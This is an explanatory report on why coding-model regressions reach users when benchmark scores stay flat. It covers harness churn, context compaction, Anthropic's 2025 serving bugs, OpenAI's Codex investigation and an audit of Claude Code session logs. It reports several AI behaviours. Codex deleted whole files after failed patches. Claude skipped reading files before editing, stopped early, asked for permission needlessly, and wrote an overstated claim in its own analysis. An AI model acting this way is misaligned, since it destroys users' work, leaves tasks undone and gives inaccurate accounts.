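# Why developers see coding models get worse when benchmarks do not

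## What a benchmark score measures and what a developer sees

An AI coding tool takes a request in ordinary language, reads and edits a software project's files, runs commands and reports back. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. Vendors and researchers compare the models inside such tools with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. People who use the tools all day also compare the models, mostly from memory, and often report a regression (a fall in quality from an earlier version or state of the same product) that the published scores do not show.

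In a typical case from April 2026, many heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of ignored instructions, bad shortcuts and more mistakes on complex work, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). An analysis that appeared to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, concluded that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had set the tool's effort to the maximum and still found it "extremely sloppy". Yet the flagship model was still called Claude Opus 4.6, and the scores published under that name had not changed. Some users suspected that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model to save computing power. Anthropic denied this but agreed that it had adjusted the default level of reasoning, Axios reported in *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*.

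### The path of one request

When a developer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, the request goes first to the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, files, instructions and memory. Claude Code and Codex are both harnesses. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness combines the request with a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer didn't type), a file of project rules, notes from earlier sessions, and any earlier conversation. All of this text has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

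The harness also attaches a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers or acts. More thinking generally improves the output, but it takes longer and costs more. The harness then sends the package to the vendor's servers, where the model, a set of numbers called weights that were learned in training, turns it into a reply.

For a request like this one, the model's first reply is usually a call to run the test suite. The harness runs it, adds the output to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. Later replies may call for a search or an edit, and the cycle sometimes repeats for dozens of steps. When the context window is nearly full, the harness replaces the history with a summary so that work can continue, which is called compaction. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in this process.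 A developer who ruled out changes to the database early in a session may find a few hours later that the rule is gone, even though nobody has changed any software.

The model name on the screen refers to the weights, though a vendor can put new weights behind an old name. Some vendors therefore publish snapshots, dated versions that they say will not change. Other companies release their weights openly, so anyone can keep a copy. A frozen model is one whose version stays fixed in either of these ways while people judge it. Even then, the servers, the effort setting, the system prompt and the rest of the harness can still change. Anthropic eventually attributed the April complaints to three changes of this kind in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

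The harness probably changes most often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex averaged 12.4 releases a week over its first ten months. Many such tools update themselves unless the user opts out. To test how this affects quality, the study ran one self-hosted open-weight model under 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness, on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks, twice per release. The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39% with no significant trend, but token use rose from about 391,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones.

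Changes to the harness probably caused some of that variation, but less than the raw range of 16 percentage points suggests. Two identical runs agreed on 87.7% of tasks, which Ben Sghaier and colleagues take as a sign that chance plays little part. That seems to understate the role of chance, since about one task in eight came out differently when nothing had changed. A rough calculation from that figure suggests that 35 equally good releases would spread over some 10 points by chance alone.

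Other experiments show larger effects. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises an experiment by Lewis (2026) that kept the model and the tasks the same and changed only how the harness managed a tight context window. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169.

### How a SWE-bench type test runs

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the design behind most of the scores that vendors quote for this kind of work. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests and ran without errors.

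Each became a task. The system under test receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch (a file of edits). The graders apply the patch and run tests that the system has not seen. At least one of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. A median of 51 more per task check that existing features still work. A task counts as resolved if all the tests pass, and the pass rate is the share of tasks resolved.

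The tasks require small changes to large codebases. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human solution changes 33 lines in one or two files.

Later versions keep the scheme and repair the tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human annotators, was the standard for a while but lost that place because of its own flaws. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a current descendant, has 642 tasks in several programming languages. It allows no network access beyond the model itself and grades every patch in a clean copy of the project. Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code at the "xhigh" effort setting, resolves 99.4% of the tasks, all but four.

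A score of 99.4% can hardly rise if the model improves, and it falls only if the model gets bad enough to fail tasks it now passes with ease. If the model needs more corrections than it used to, or writes clumsier code that still works, the score stays the same. The benchmark's 51 hardest tasks separate systems better, but the counts are small. Opus 5 resolves 98.0% of them and Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, resolves 92.2%, a difference of three tasks.

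Dan and colleagues rightly list each score with its model, effort setting and harness, because the score depends on all three. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 58.0% in Claude Code and 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use that spread to argue that a leaderboard compares whole systems under the names of models. They work at Tessl, which builds its own harness, and some harness makers may have tuned for the leaderboard. The gaps look smaller on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 ranges from 64.9% to 72.7% across four harnesses in figures collected by *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), though the settings behind those figures do not all match. That range of about eight points is still larger than the improvement many vendors claim for a new model over its predecessor.

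A developer who spends six weeks in one codebase gives the model tasks that depend on each other. A shortcut taken on Tuesday can cause a bug on Thursday, and the model often has to work with code it wrote earlier. The developer also cares whether a change follows the project's conventions and reuses existing code. Gorinova and colleagues point out that hidden tests check only local behaviour, so an agent can pass all of them while degrading the codebase in ways a human reviewer would immediately reject. Her sessions run long enough to trigger compaction, and she interrupts, corrects the model and changes her mind. A benchmark task, by contrast, starts from a clean copy of the codebase, runs once without her and ends when the model submits a patch.

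A developer's requests are also vaguer than benchmark tasks, and fixing vague benchmark tasks widens the difference. In one task that Dan and colleagues examined, two systems reported an application's name as "Sample.app", which the instructions allowed, but the hidden test expected "Sample". The team fixed this by stating the requirement in the instructions. They repaired 119 tasks with gaps of this kind, as a fair test requires. At work, a request with the same gap is an underspecified task, meaning that it leaves out information needed to do it as the user intends. The developer wants the model to ask for that information, but a benchmark has nobody to answer.

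Three complaints recur in developers' accounts. The first is weaker deduction: the model no longer works out the cause of a bug from evidence that would once have been enough. The second is that it does not ask when a request is unclear, and confidently builds the wrong thing. The third is uneven execution over many steps, where the tool does most things well but misses one, or fails at a task it completed on another day. A SWE-bench-type score can reflect weaker deduction if the decline is large, but it does not measure whether the model asks when it should, and averaging hides the uneven execution. The complaints are not all consistent, since the AMD analysis, as Nolan reports, found that Claude had begun to ask for permission unnecessarily.

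### Six explanations for the same complaint

When a developer says that a model has become worse and the benchmark shows nothing, any of the following could be true.

1. The product changed. The vendor altered the weights, the harness, the system prompt or the default effort. Running the old and the new version on the same tasks can show this, if the old version is still available.
2. The serving changed. Weights and harness are the same, but the machines or software that run the model introduce errors. Trouble of this kind tends to hit some requests and spare others, and outsiders can hardly see why.
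3. The user's standard or tasks changed. People get used to what once impressed them, or hand over harder work because the easy work went well.
4. A new version traded one quality for another. It solves more problems, say, and follows instructions less closely, and this user needed the instructions followed.
5. The benchmark does not measure what changed.
6. Chance. Models do not give the same result every time. A tool that fails one request in eight at random will fail three in a row about once in 500 tries, and with enough users that happens to somebody all day long.

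Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, if a benchmark doesn't measure the behavior developers are complaining about, that explains only why the score stayed the same. If the complaint is right, something else must have changed.

Developers make the same complaints whether the product has changed or their own judgment has, which makes the two causes especially hard to tell apart. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) explains that separating them requires people to judge one unchanged model repeatedly over a long period, without knowing which model it is. Everyday use meets none of these conditions, because developers know what they are using, the tool updates itself, and they compare it with their memory of last month.

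### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

The dispute over whether models get worse after release predates coding agents. In the first half of 2023, many users became convinced that GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had declined. OpenAI denied that it had degraded the model. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) appeared to confirm the decline. It compared how the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 answered the same questions and found large differences.

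One test asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 to solve 50 easy programming problems and return only the code. The share of answers that ran as given and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version wrapped its code in triple quotes, which make code display neatly in a chat window but stopped the program from running. With the extra text removed, 52% of the March answers and 70% of the June answers were correct, so the June version was better at solving the problems even though it was worse at following the instruction.

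In the other well-known test, the model had to say whether a number such as 17,077 is prime, thinking step by step. Every number in the first version of the study was prime, so Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers with no small factors. They found that the March version of the model called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. Because the original test contained only primes, this switch from one fixed guess to the other looked like a collapse in accuracy.

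From this they drew a distinction between capability and behaviour that has outlasted the dispute. A capability is something a model can do, while behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Later training can change behaviour a great deal without changing capability. They read the tests as showing changed behaviour but no evidence of lost capability.

The result on prime numbers is harder to interpret than the coding result. A revised version of the study, from October 2023, used 500 primes and 500 composites drawn at random, and accuracy still fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. On the primes alone, it fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The March version had also recognised about 70% of the composites, so it was not simply answering "prime" every time. Most composites drawn at random are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could identify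 those when it wrote out its steps. The June version had lost that useful behaviour under the same prompt, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. It would take a separate test to find out whether the June version could still do the task under another prompt.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not tell users that they had imagined the problem. People build habits, and sometimes whole products, around the way a model responds, and a change in behaviour can disrupt these just as a loss of capability can. The software developer Simon Willison thought it more likely that users were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. But Willison (2023) also objected that OpenAI changed its models every few months without release notes, so the people who depended on them had to guess what had changed.

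## Two company investigations in autumn 2025

In April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had declined since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loads the same unchanging model file. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a comment that Willison reposted. His answer addressed the model's weights, but a lot of other software also handles a request before the user gets a reply, and some of it malfunctioned in August 2025.

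Anthropic published its account of the faults in September 2025. OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in October and published its findings at the end of the month. Both companies had records that users lack, such as which machine handled a request. Anthropic found three faults and considers them the whole explanation. OpenAI found several small problems and no large one, and it missed a fault that a user tracked down in January.

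### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised code, and Anthropic wants users to get the same quality from all of them.

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), some users reported worse answers in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. The Decoder reported that by late August developers were sharing examples widely on Reddit, X and YouTube. Anthropic began to investigate because the complaints persisted and became more frequent.

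The earliest fault was in routing. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens. From 5 August, about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the software that spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to them. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Anthropic does not explain why a server set up for long contexts gives worse answers to short requests, or how much worse they were. It corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to its own platform by 16 September and to Bedrock by 18 September.

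Another fault corrupted the text of some replies. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the serving software then draws one. On 25 August Anthropic put a wrong configuration on the TPU servers behind its own service. An optimisation meant to speed them up then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got replies with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

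The remaining fault was in how the software picks the next token, and it had a longer history. The software takes the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999, and draws only from those, which keeps out nonsense. To do this, it has to sort the probabilities, but the models are spread over dozens of chips, so the probabilities it must compare are on different chips.

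In December 2024 Anthropic had noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature, a setting for randomness, was zero. At that setting the software should always choose the most probable token. The cause was a mismatch in precision. The model computes probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler (the program that turns code into instructions for the chip) converts some of the operations to 32 bits because the chip is built for 32-bit operations. The 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits, so hypothetical probabilities of 0.4120 and 0.4130 become the same number in 16 bits but remain different in 32. Two steps that use different precision can therefore give different results for which token is most probable, and that token may be dropped. The engineers added a workaround.

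On 26 August 2025 they deployed rewritten sampling code that fixed the precision problem, and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. But the workaround had been hiding a worse bug. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the code used a method called approximate top-k, which is allowed to make mistakes among the least likely tokens, where they should do no harm. But with certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together) and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. Suppose a model gives a closing bracket a 97% probability of coming next. If the method drops the bracket, the software has to choose among tokens that together had only a 3% probability.

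The bug was also intermittent, depending on which operations ran just before or after and even on whether debugging tools were on, so a prompt could work perfectly once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and rolled back the change there on 4 September. Users' reports about Opus 3 then fitted the same pattern, and the company rolled back the change there on 12 September. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change on that model too, as a precaution. Afterwards it switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

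On 9 September, Anthropic wrote in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that a bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, and it thanked users whose detailed reports had helped to isolate the problems. It also called the routing fault resolved, although, judging by the dates in the postmortem, the fix may have taken another week to reach everyone on Anthropic's own platform. A developer who still got poor answers on 10 September and checked the log would have had some reason to think she was imagining the problem.

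Many users suspected that Anthropic was reducing model quality to save computing power. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company's denial: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Nobody outside the company can check this, but its account is detailed and unflattering enough to be fairly credible. The users were probably wrong about the intention, but efforts to serve the model efficiently did make it worse. The corrupted text came from a speed optimisation, the approximate method was used because it was fast, and a load-balancing change turned a minor routing fault into a serious one.

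### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the model by hand, and the change goes first to a small "canary" group. All three faults got past these checks. In a passage that Willison quoted in *Anthropic* (2025), the company admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture" the decline people were complaining about. One reason it gave was that the model can usually correct its own isolated mistakes.

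A model can protect its benchmark score by recovering from errors. Suppose a stray Thai character lands in a command during a task like those in SWE-bench. The command fails, the model reads the error message, tries again and eventually submits a patch that passes the hidden tests. The benchmark records a success, but a developer watching the same session would have seen the garbled command and waited while the model corrected it.

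Whether an evaluation could detect the routing fault also depended on where it ran. The long-context servers and the ordinary ones both worked as configured, but some requests went to the wrong kind of server. An evaluation sent straight to an ordinary server would therefore have found nothing wrong. Anthropic does not describe the path its evaluation requests took, but it now runs quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors of this kind, which suggests that the path was part of the problem.

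The complaints were also hard to interpret. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and together they looked like random deterioration. Privacy rules limited when engineers could look at conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately connected the two because such changes are routine. Anthropic had no good way to compare the dates of complaints with the dates of its deployments.

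Besides the tests in production, the company developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working serving code from broken code. It added a pre-deployment check for unexpected characters and promised better tools for following up users' reports. These steps did not prevent the next wave of complaints in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) attributes those complaints to changes in the product around the model.

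Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News whom InfoQ quotes, thought Anthropic was drawing the wrong lesson. He was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a single piece of code, and by a plan that relied on more evaluations. He has a point about the compiler bug, because an engineer can compare the approximate method's answer with the exact one without asking a model to fix any software. But the test would have needed the right batch size and the right operations running before and after, and a unit test normally isolates code from those conditions. Such a test would not have helped with the routing fault, because the sampling code there was fine.

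### How a small average hides a large loss

A fault that affects "a small percentage" of requests can still affect many developers. About 30% of the developers who used Claude Code during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This is partly because a harness may send dozens of requests for a single task. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, the chance of at least one misrouted request would be 30% after 45 requests and 98% after 500.

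By that calculation, nearly all heavy users should have encountered the fault, so 30% looks low. This must be partly because some people used other models or hardly used the tool. But the routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages were likely to go to the server that had handled the earlier request. Serving systems commonly work this way because the server can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation. As a result, a developer whose session began on the wrong server tended to get one degraded answer after another, while a colleague got none. Starting a new conversation would probably have given the first developer another chance of reaching a good server, but she had no reason to know that.

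A hypothetical example shows how much the clustering matters. Suppose 1,000 developers each run 20 sessions a week, and 70% of the sessions succeed. A fault then hits 5% of all sessions and lowers their success rate to 40%. The overall success rate falls by 1.5 points, to 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 40 = 68.5%.

If the bad sessions are spread evenly, each developer has about one a week and loses about a third of a successful session, which nobody would notice. If they all fall on 50 people, those people's success rate drops by 30 percentage points, and they have 8 successful sessions a week instead of 14. With an unchanged tool, a week that bad would happen by chance only about once in 200 weeks, so these 50 have good reason to think something has changed. The other 950 would report no change, and the average success rate across all 1,000 developers is 68.5% in both cases.

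A fall of 1.5 points would be hard to detect with a benchmark. In the experiment with Qwen Code releases, identical runs had different outcomes on about one task in eight. At that rate, the scores from two runs of a 500-task benchmark typically differ by about 1.6 points even if nothing has changed. Running the benchmark many times would reduce the noise, but splitting the results by server is far more efficient. In the invented example, a hundred sessions from each kind of server would show a gap of 30 points, more than four times what chance usually produces in samples of that size.

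Anthropic's real figures also differed sharply between platforms. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. In late August, a developer on Vertex AI could have accurately reported that Claude was as good as ever, while one on Anthropic's own service could have accurately reported that it had become much worse.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

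Complaints about Codex increased around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding. The complaints on OpenAI's forum were often hard to act on. In a long thread called *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one user found the tool "almost unusable even for the smallest tasks", and several others wrote that it kept hanging. An outage, a slow network or a problem on their own machines could have caused the hanging.

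OpenAI saw no sign that Codex had got worse, either in its staff's own use or in its main product statistics. It still had a group of engineers investigate the complaints full time for a week. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) described what he and the Codex team did and found.

They first updated Codex's feedback command so that users could mark a result as good, bad or a bug, and engineers could trace the conversation through OpenAI's systems to the hardware that had run the model. They were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. Anthropic had lacked this kind of link between complaints and hardware in August.

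OpenAI also reduced the number of ways users' setups could differ. All its employees switched to the setup that outside customers had. The team removed over 60 feature flags, which turn a piece of code on for some users and off for others, and began removing 80 more. With dozens of flags, two people who believe they are using the same product may have different combinations of flags that nobody has tested.

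A dedicated squad then checked possible causes one by one. It also trained statistical models to predict how many users would keep using Codex from hour to hour, given the model, the Codex version, the operating system, the time of day, the subscription type and the machines involved. Retention is a crude measure of quality, since people also stop when they finish their work or take a break. But it covers all users, including those who never complain, and it can help identify a group of machines worth testing.

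Evaluations on each type of hardware showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, and the retention models gave that finding some support. OpenAI took the machines out of service. Tibo does not give the size of the difference.

The finding about compaction probably matters more to people who work in long sessions. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and OpenAI found in its evaluations that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, partly because Codex had been making summaries of summaries. If each summary kept, for example, 90% of the important details, 73% would be left after three rounds. OpenAI changed the procedure to avoid this and added a warning that long conversations with several compactions can make the model less accurate.

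Sessions with many compactions are also long, and Tibo does not say whether the evaluations separated the two effects, which takes a controlled experiment. Either way, this kind of decline can happen without anything having broken. Compaction lets a developer continue a session when she would once have had to start a new one. She therefore spends more of her day with a model working from a summary, and to her, Codex seems to have become worse since September.

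Codex edits files with a tool that applies a patch. One of the smaller findings was that when a patch failed, the model sometimes deleted the whole file and rewrote it from scratch. If the developer interrupted it before the rewrite finished, or the rewrite failed, the file was lost. OpenAI planned to limit such risky sequences of edits in the following week and to train future models to avoid them.

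The other was a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the model's choice of tokens to keep the output in a required form. The bug produced token sequences unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model would switch language mid-sentence. In Tibo's example, an explanation of some C# code begins in English and ends in Korean. OpenAI said the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Claude users had seen almost the same symptom in August, but from a different cause, so foreign characters in a reply are good evidence of a serving fault but do little to identify which one.

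Some users complained that tasks took much longer than before, although OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved. But in a few of the conversations users had sent in, the model was retrying commands with longer and longer time limits. The engineers had designed GPT-5-Codex to be persistent, and these retries were an unhelpful form of that persistence.

Developers were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, while OpenAI's evaluations favoured simple setups and short, focused conversations. Tool descriptions take up room in the context window, which may be one reason compaction became more frequent even though sessions stayed about the same length. Tibo does not make that connection, and it would need checking.

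The team also ruled out several possible causes. It evaluated every Codex version from 0.40 onwards and found that they performed equally well, with about 10% fewer tokens used after an improvement in version 0.45. Neither two months of prompt changes nor the web search feature had caused a regression. Engineers reviewed more than 100 code changes to the interface that carries requests to the model, and compared what the model had received over several months. They found two extra line breaks around the description of the tools and concluded that these made no difference.

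Tibo concluded that a mixture of changing behaviour and smaller faults, rather than a single large problem, explained a consistent decline. That is plausible, but he gives figures for how many people were affected only for the sampling bug, so we can't tell how much of the complaining the listed problems account for.

Tibo describes comparisons between versions of the harness, prompts and machines, but none between successive snapshots of the model, which leaves a gap. In a 23 September update to *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), OpenAI announced that the model snapshot behind the name GPT-5-Codex would be "regularly updated". If OpenAI updated the snapshot that autumn, developers got different weights under the same name.

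### The fault that OpenAI missed

On 8 January 2026, developer John Zachary Fitch opened issue 8945 in Codex's public bug list. He had found a fault that OpenAI shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before the company published its investigation. Fitch tells the story in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* on his personal website, where he also presents it to potential employers.

When Codex runs a command, it starts another program and passes it environment variables, which are named settings. Two of these, LD_LIBRARY_PATH on Linux and DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH on a Mac, list the folders where programs look for shared libraries, including those that do fast mathematics or use a graphics processor. Starting with version 0.43.0, Codex deleted both variables at startup as a security precaution. A program launched by Codex then might not find the fast library. Often it gave no error and used a slower library,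 or did the work on the CPU instead of the graphics processor.

Most developers would never have noticed the fault, because their programs find the libraries in other ways. Fitch timed a matrix calculation that did depend on the variables. It took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, a factor of 11. He also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work on graphics processors, but doesn't name the workload.

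OpenAI confirmed the main part of this. An engineer there merged a correction the next day, and OpenAI thanked Fitch in the release notes for version 0.80.0, which describe "10x+ performance regressions". According to the note on the fix, OpenAI was not responding to a known security problem when it added the precaution, but did so because "it seemed like a prudent thing to do from a security perspective". The note also cites an earlier issue on the same subject, so Fitch was apparently not the only user to run into it.

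Fitch is therefore right that the October investigation missed a real regression, but he goes too far when he writes that OpenAI's team searched for weeks and found no root cause. Tibo describes one intensive week that found several causes. This fault also can't have set off the wave of complaints, which was already building around 15 September, two weeks before the affected version came out. It slowed certain programs on certain machines and had no direct effect on how well the model reasoned.

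OpenAI had compared versions from before and after the fault appeared, and the scores did not change. The test machines probably did not rely on the deleted variables, and a slower calculation does not lower the pass rate unless it hits a time limit. OpenAI's analysis of delays covered its own servers, but the lost time was on the user's computer. Codex also deleted the variables before its main program started, which was too early for the usual diagnostic tools. Only the released version did this, so an engineer who investigated with a debug build would not have seen the fault.

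This fault may have caused some of the model's retries with increasingly long time limits, since a command that takes 11 times as long is likely to exceed its limit. Fitch lists timeouts among the consequences, but nobody has published a check of whether the fault explains any of the October reports.

### What the companies could see and what users could see

Anthropic could look up which servers had received a request and what it had deployed on 29 August. No user could have identified the routing fault without that information by comparing answers, however carefully. OpenAI could compare thousands of users on different hardware, which let it find a small weakness in older machines that no single user could have noticed. Users saw only the model's name, which explains why so many blamed the model.

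Developers knew what they had asked for and what a good answer would have looked like. Someone who has worked in the same codebase for weeks can often recognise a bad answer even if it contains no error message and passes every automatic check. Anthropic's engineers often could not read the conversation. Fitch also had a computer on which the fault occurred, which OpenAI did not. His basic test took a minute and required no judgment about the quality of a model. He printed the two variables in his own terminal and then had Codex print them. If the results differed, Codex had changed something.

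The companies could do much more with a good report. Anthropic asks users for specific changes they have noticed, examples of unexpected behaviour and patterns across different kinds of work. Fitch supplied measurements, a way to reproduce the problem and the code change he blamed for it. OpenAI merged a correction within a day, after the fault had been in the product for over three months. An engineer could not tell whether a post saying that Codex "always got stuck" described the same fault.

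A developer who suspects a regression usually has better evidence than her memory, because tools like Claude Code and Codex keep logs of the prompts, commands and replies in each session. She can use these logs to compare what the tool did on a given date with what it did a month earlier, although they do not show which server answered.

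## One team's audit of its Claude Code logs, early 2026

Stella Laurenzo, the AMD director whose complaint Nolan reported, had logs of this kind. According to VentureBeat (2026), she filed an issue in Claude Code's public bug list on 2 April 2026, supported by an analysis of 6,852 session files. Ben Vanik, who built the tools for the analysis, posted the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude wrote most of the text from his data.

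The logs run from 30 January to 1 April and cover four projects. Three are parts of IREE, an open-source compiler that prepares machine-learning models to run on different chips, and the fourth is Bureau, a system for running many agents together. The work included low-level C code and GPU drivers. Agents had more than 5,000 words of project rules to follow and often ran for half an hour or longer without supervision. Vanik says Claude met his expectations in January, began to slip in February and was "a complete and utter loss" in March.

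### Turning sessions into counts

The logs recorded all 234,760 tool calls, which are requests from the model for the harness to read, search or edit a file or run a command. Claude sorted them by date and counted instances of several habits that a reviewer would care about.

The main measure is the number of times the model reads files per edit. A model that has read the tests and the surrounding code is less likely to break them. A related measure is the share of edits to files that the model had not read in its recent tool history. Vanik noticed that Claude would insert new lines between a function and the comment describing it, which was one symptom of such edits.

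The team also tracks signs of trouble during the session, which a benchmark that scores only the final patch does not record. One is interrupts, when the user presses Escape, usually after seeing the model go wrong. Another is self-corrections, which are phrases like "oh wait" or "no wait" in the model's output. A third is how often the model writes out a whole file instead of changing a few lines.

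| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| Whole-file writes, as a share of all changes | 4.9% | – | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| User interrupts per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

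Vanik also wrote a script that runs whenever Claude tries to end its turn. If Claude's last message contains any of more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue", "known limitation" or "good stopping point", the script blocks the stop and instructs Claude to continue. By his count, it fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before.

The user's words changed too. The share of prompts with signs of frustration rose from 5.8% to 9.8%, and the number of positive words for each negative one fell from 4.4 to 3.0. Some of these figures sound more dramatic than they are. Use of the word "simplest" in prompts rose by 642%, but at the rates given, that is an increase from about 4 uses to about 19.

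Counting prompts is also harder when agents start other agents. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that messages written by a model can look just like messages typed by a person. A check of 100 messages from that study's most advanced user found no obvious mistakes, so the problem may be small, but Vanik doesn't describe a similar check.

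### Estimating the length of hidden thinking

Vanik believed that Claude had developed all these habits because it had begun to think less. He could not check this by reading the thinking, because Claude Code stopped storing it in early March. On 5 March, 1.5% of thinking blocks (the passages in which the model reasons before it replies or acts) had no readable text. The share was 58% on 8 March and 100% from 12 March.

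Each block still had a signature, a long string of characters that the harness sends back to the server with the rest of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, the signature contains the full thinking in encrypted form and is identical whether or not the user can see any text. Longer thinking therefore produces a longer signature. In the 7,146 blocks with visible text, the length of the signature and the length of the text had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The team could therefore estimate the length of the thinking in the other 10,725 blocks from their signatures.

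The method is reasonable. The estimates count characters in a summary of the thinking, so the true amounts were probably larger. But if the estimates fall by two-thirds, the thinking blocks very likely did become much shorter.

The estimated median length of the blocks was about 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after 12 March, when all the text was hidden. Claude wrote in its summary of the analysis that hiding the text "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality. These figures contradict that, because the blocks had shrunk by two-thirds before Claude Code hid any of them and did not shrink further when it hid them all.

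Shorter blocks also do not necessarily mean less total thinking. On 9 February, Claude Code moved to a new model, Opus 4.6, with adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide whether and how long to think for each request. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that adaptive mode also allows thinking between tool calls. Suppose a model used to write one 2,000-character plan before making ten tool calls, and now writes a 400-character note before each call. The median block is 80% shorter, but total thinking has doubled.

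The median can also hide a decline, because a request where the model skips thinking leaves no block and drops out of the calculation. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that thinking per request tends to decrease as a conversation gets longer, so a move to longer sessions would also shorten the blocks. Total thinking per task would have been a better measure. Vanik asked Anthropic to report the number of thinking tokens with each reply, and Anthropic's API now does.

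The analysis also argues that Anthropic had begun to ration thinking according to demand. Before the text disappeared, the median signature in the hour with the longest signatures was 2.6 times as long as in the hour with the shortest, and afterwards it was 8.8 times as long. But the hour with the longest signatures afterwards, 1 a.m., had only 13 blocks, and the next longest, 6 a.m., had 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is again 2.6.

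### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, replied to Laurenzo on the issue and copied the reply to Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He thanked her for her care but disputed the main conclusion. He wrote that hiding the thinking changed only the display and didn't affect the thinking itself or its budget. He said it made Claude Code faster because the server no longer had to prepare summaries that most people didn't look at, and that a setting would bring them back. He suspected that Claude's analysis had found no thinking in the logs and had not accounted for the thinking that was still taking place.

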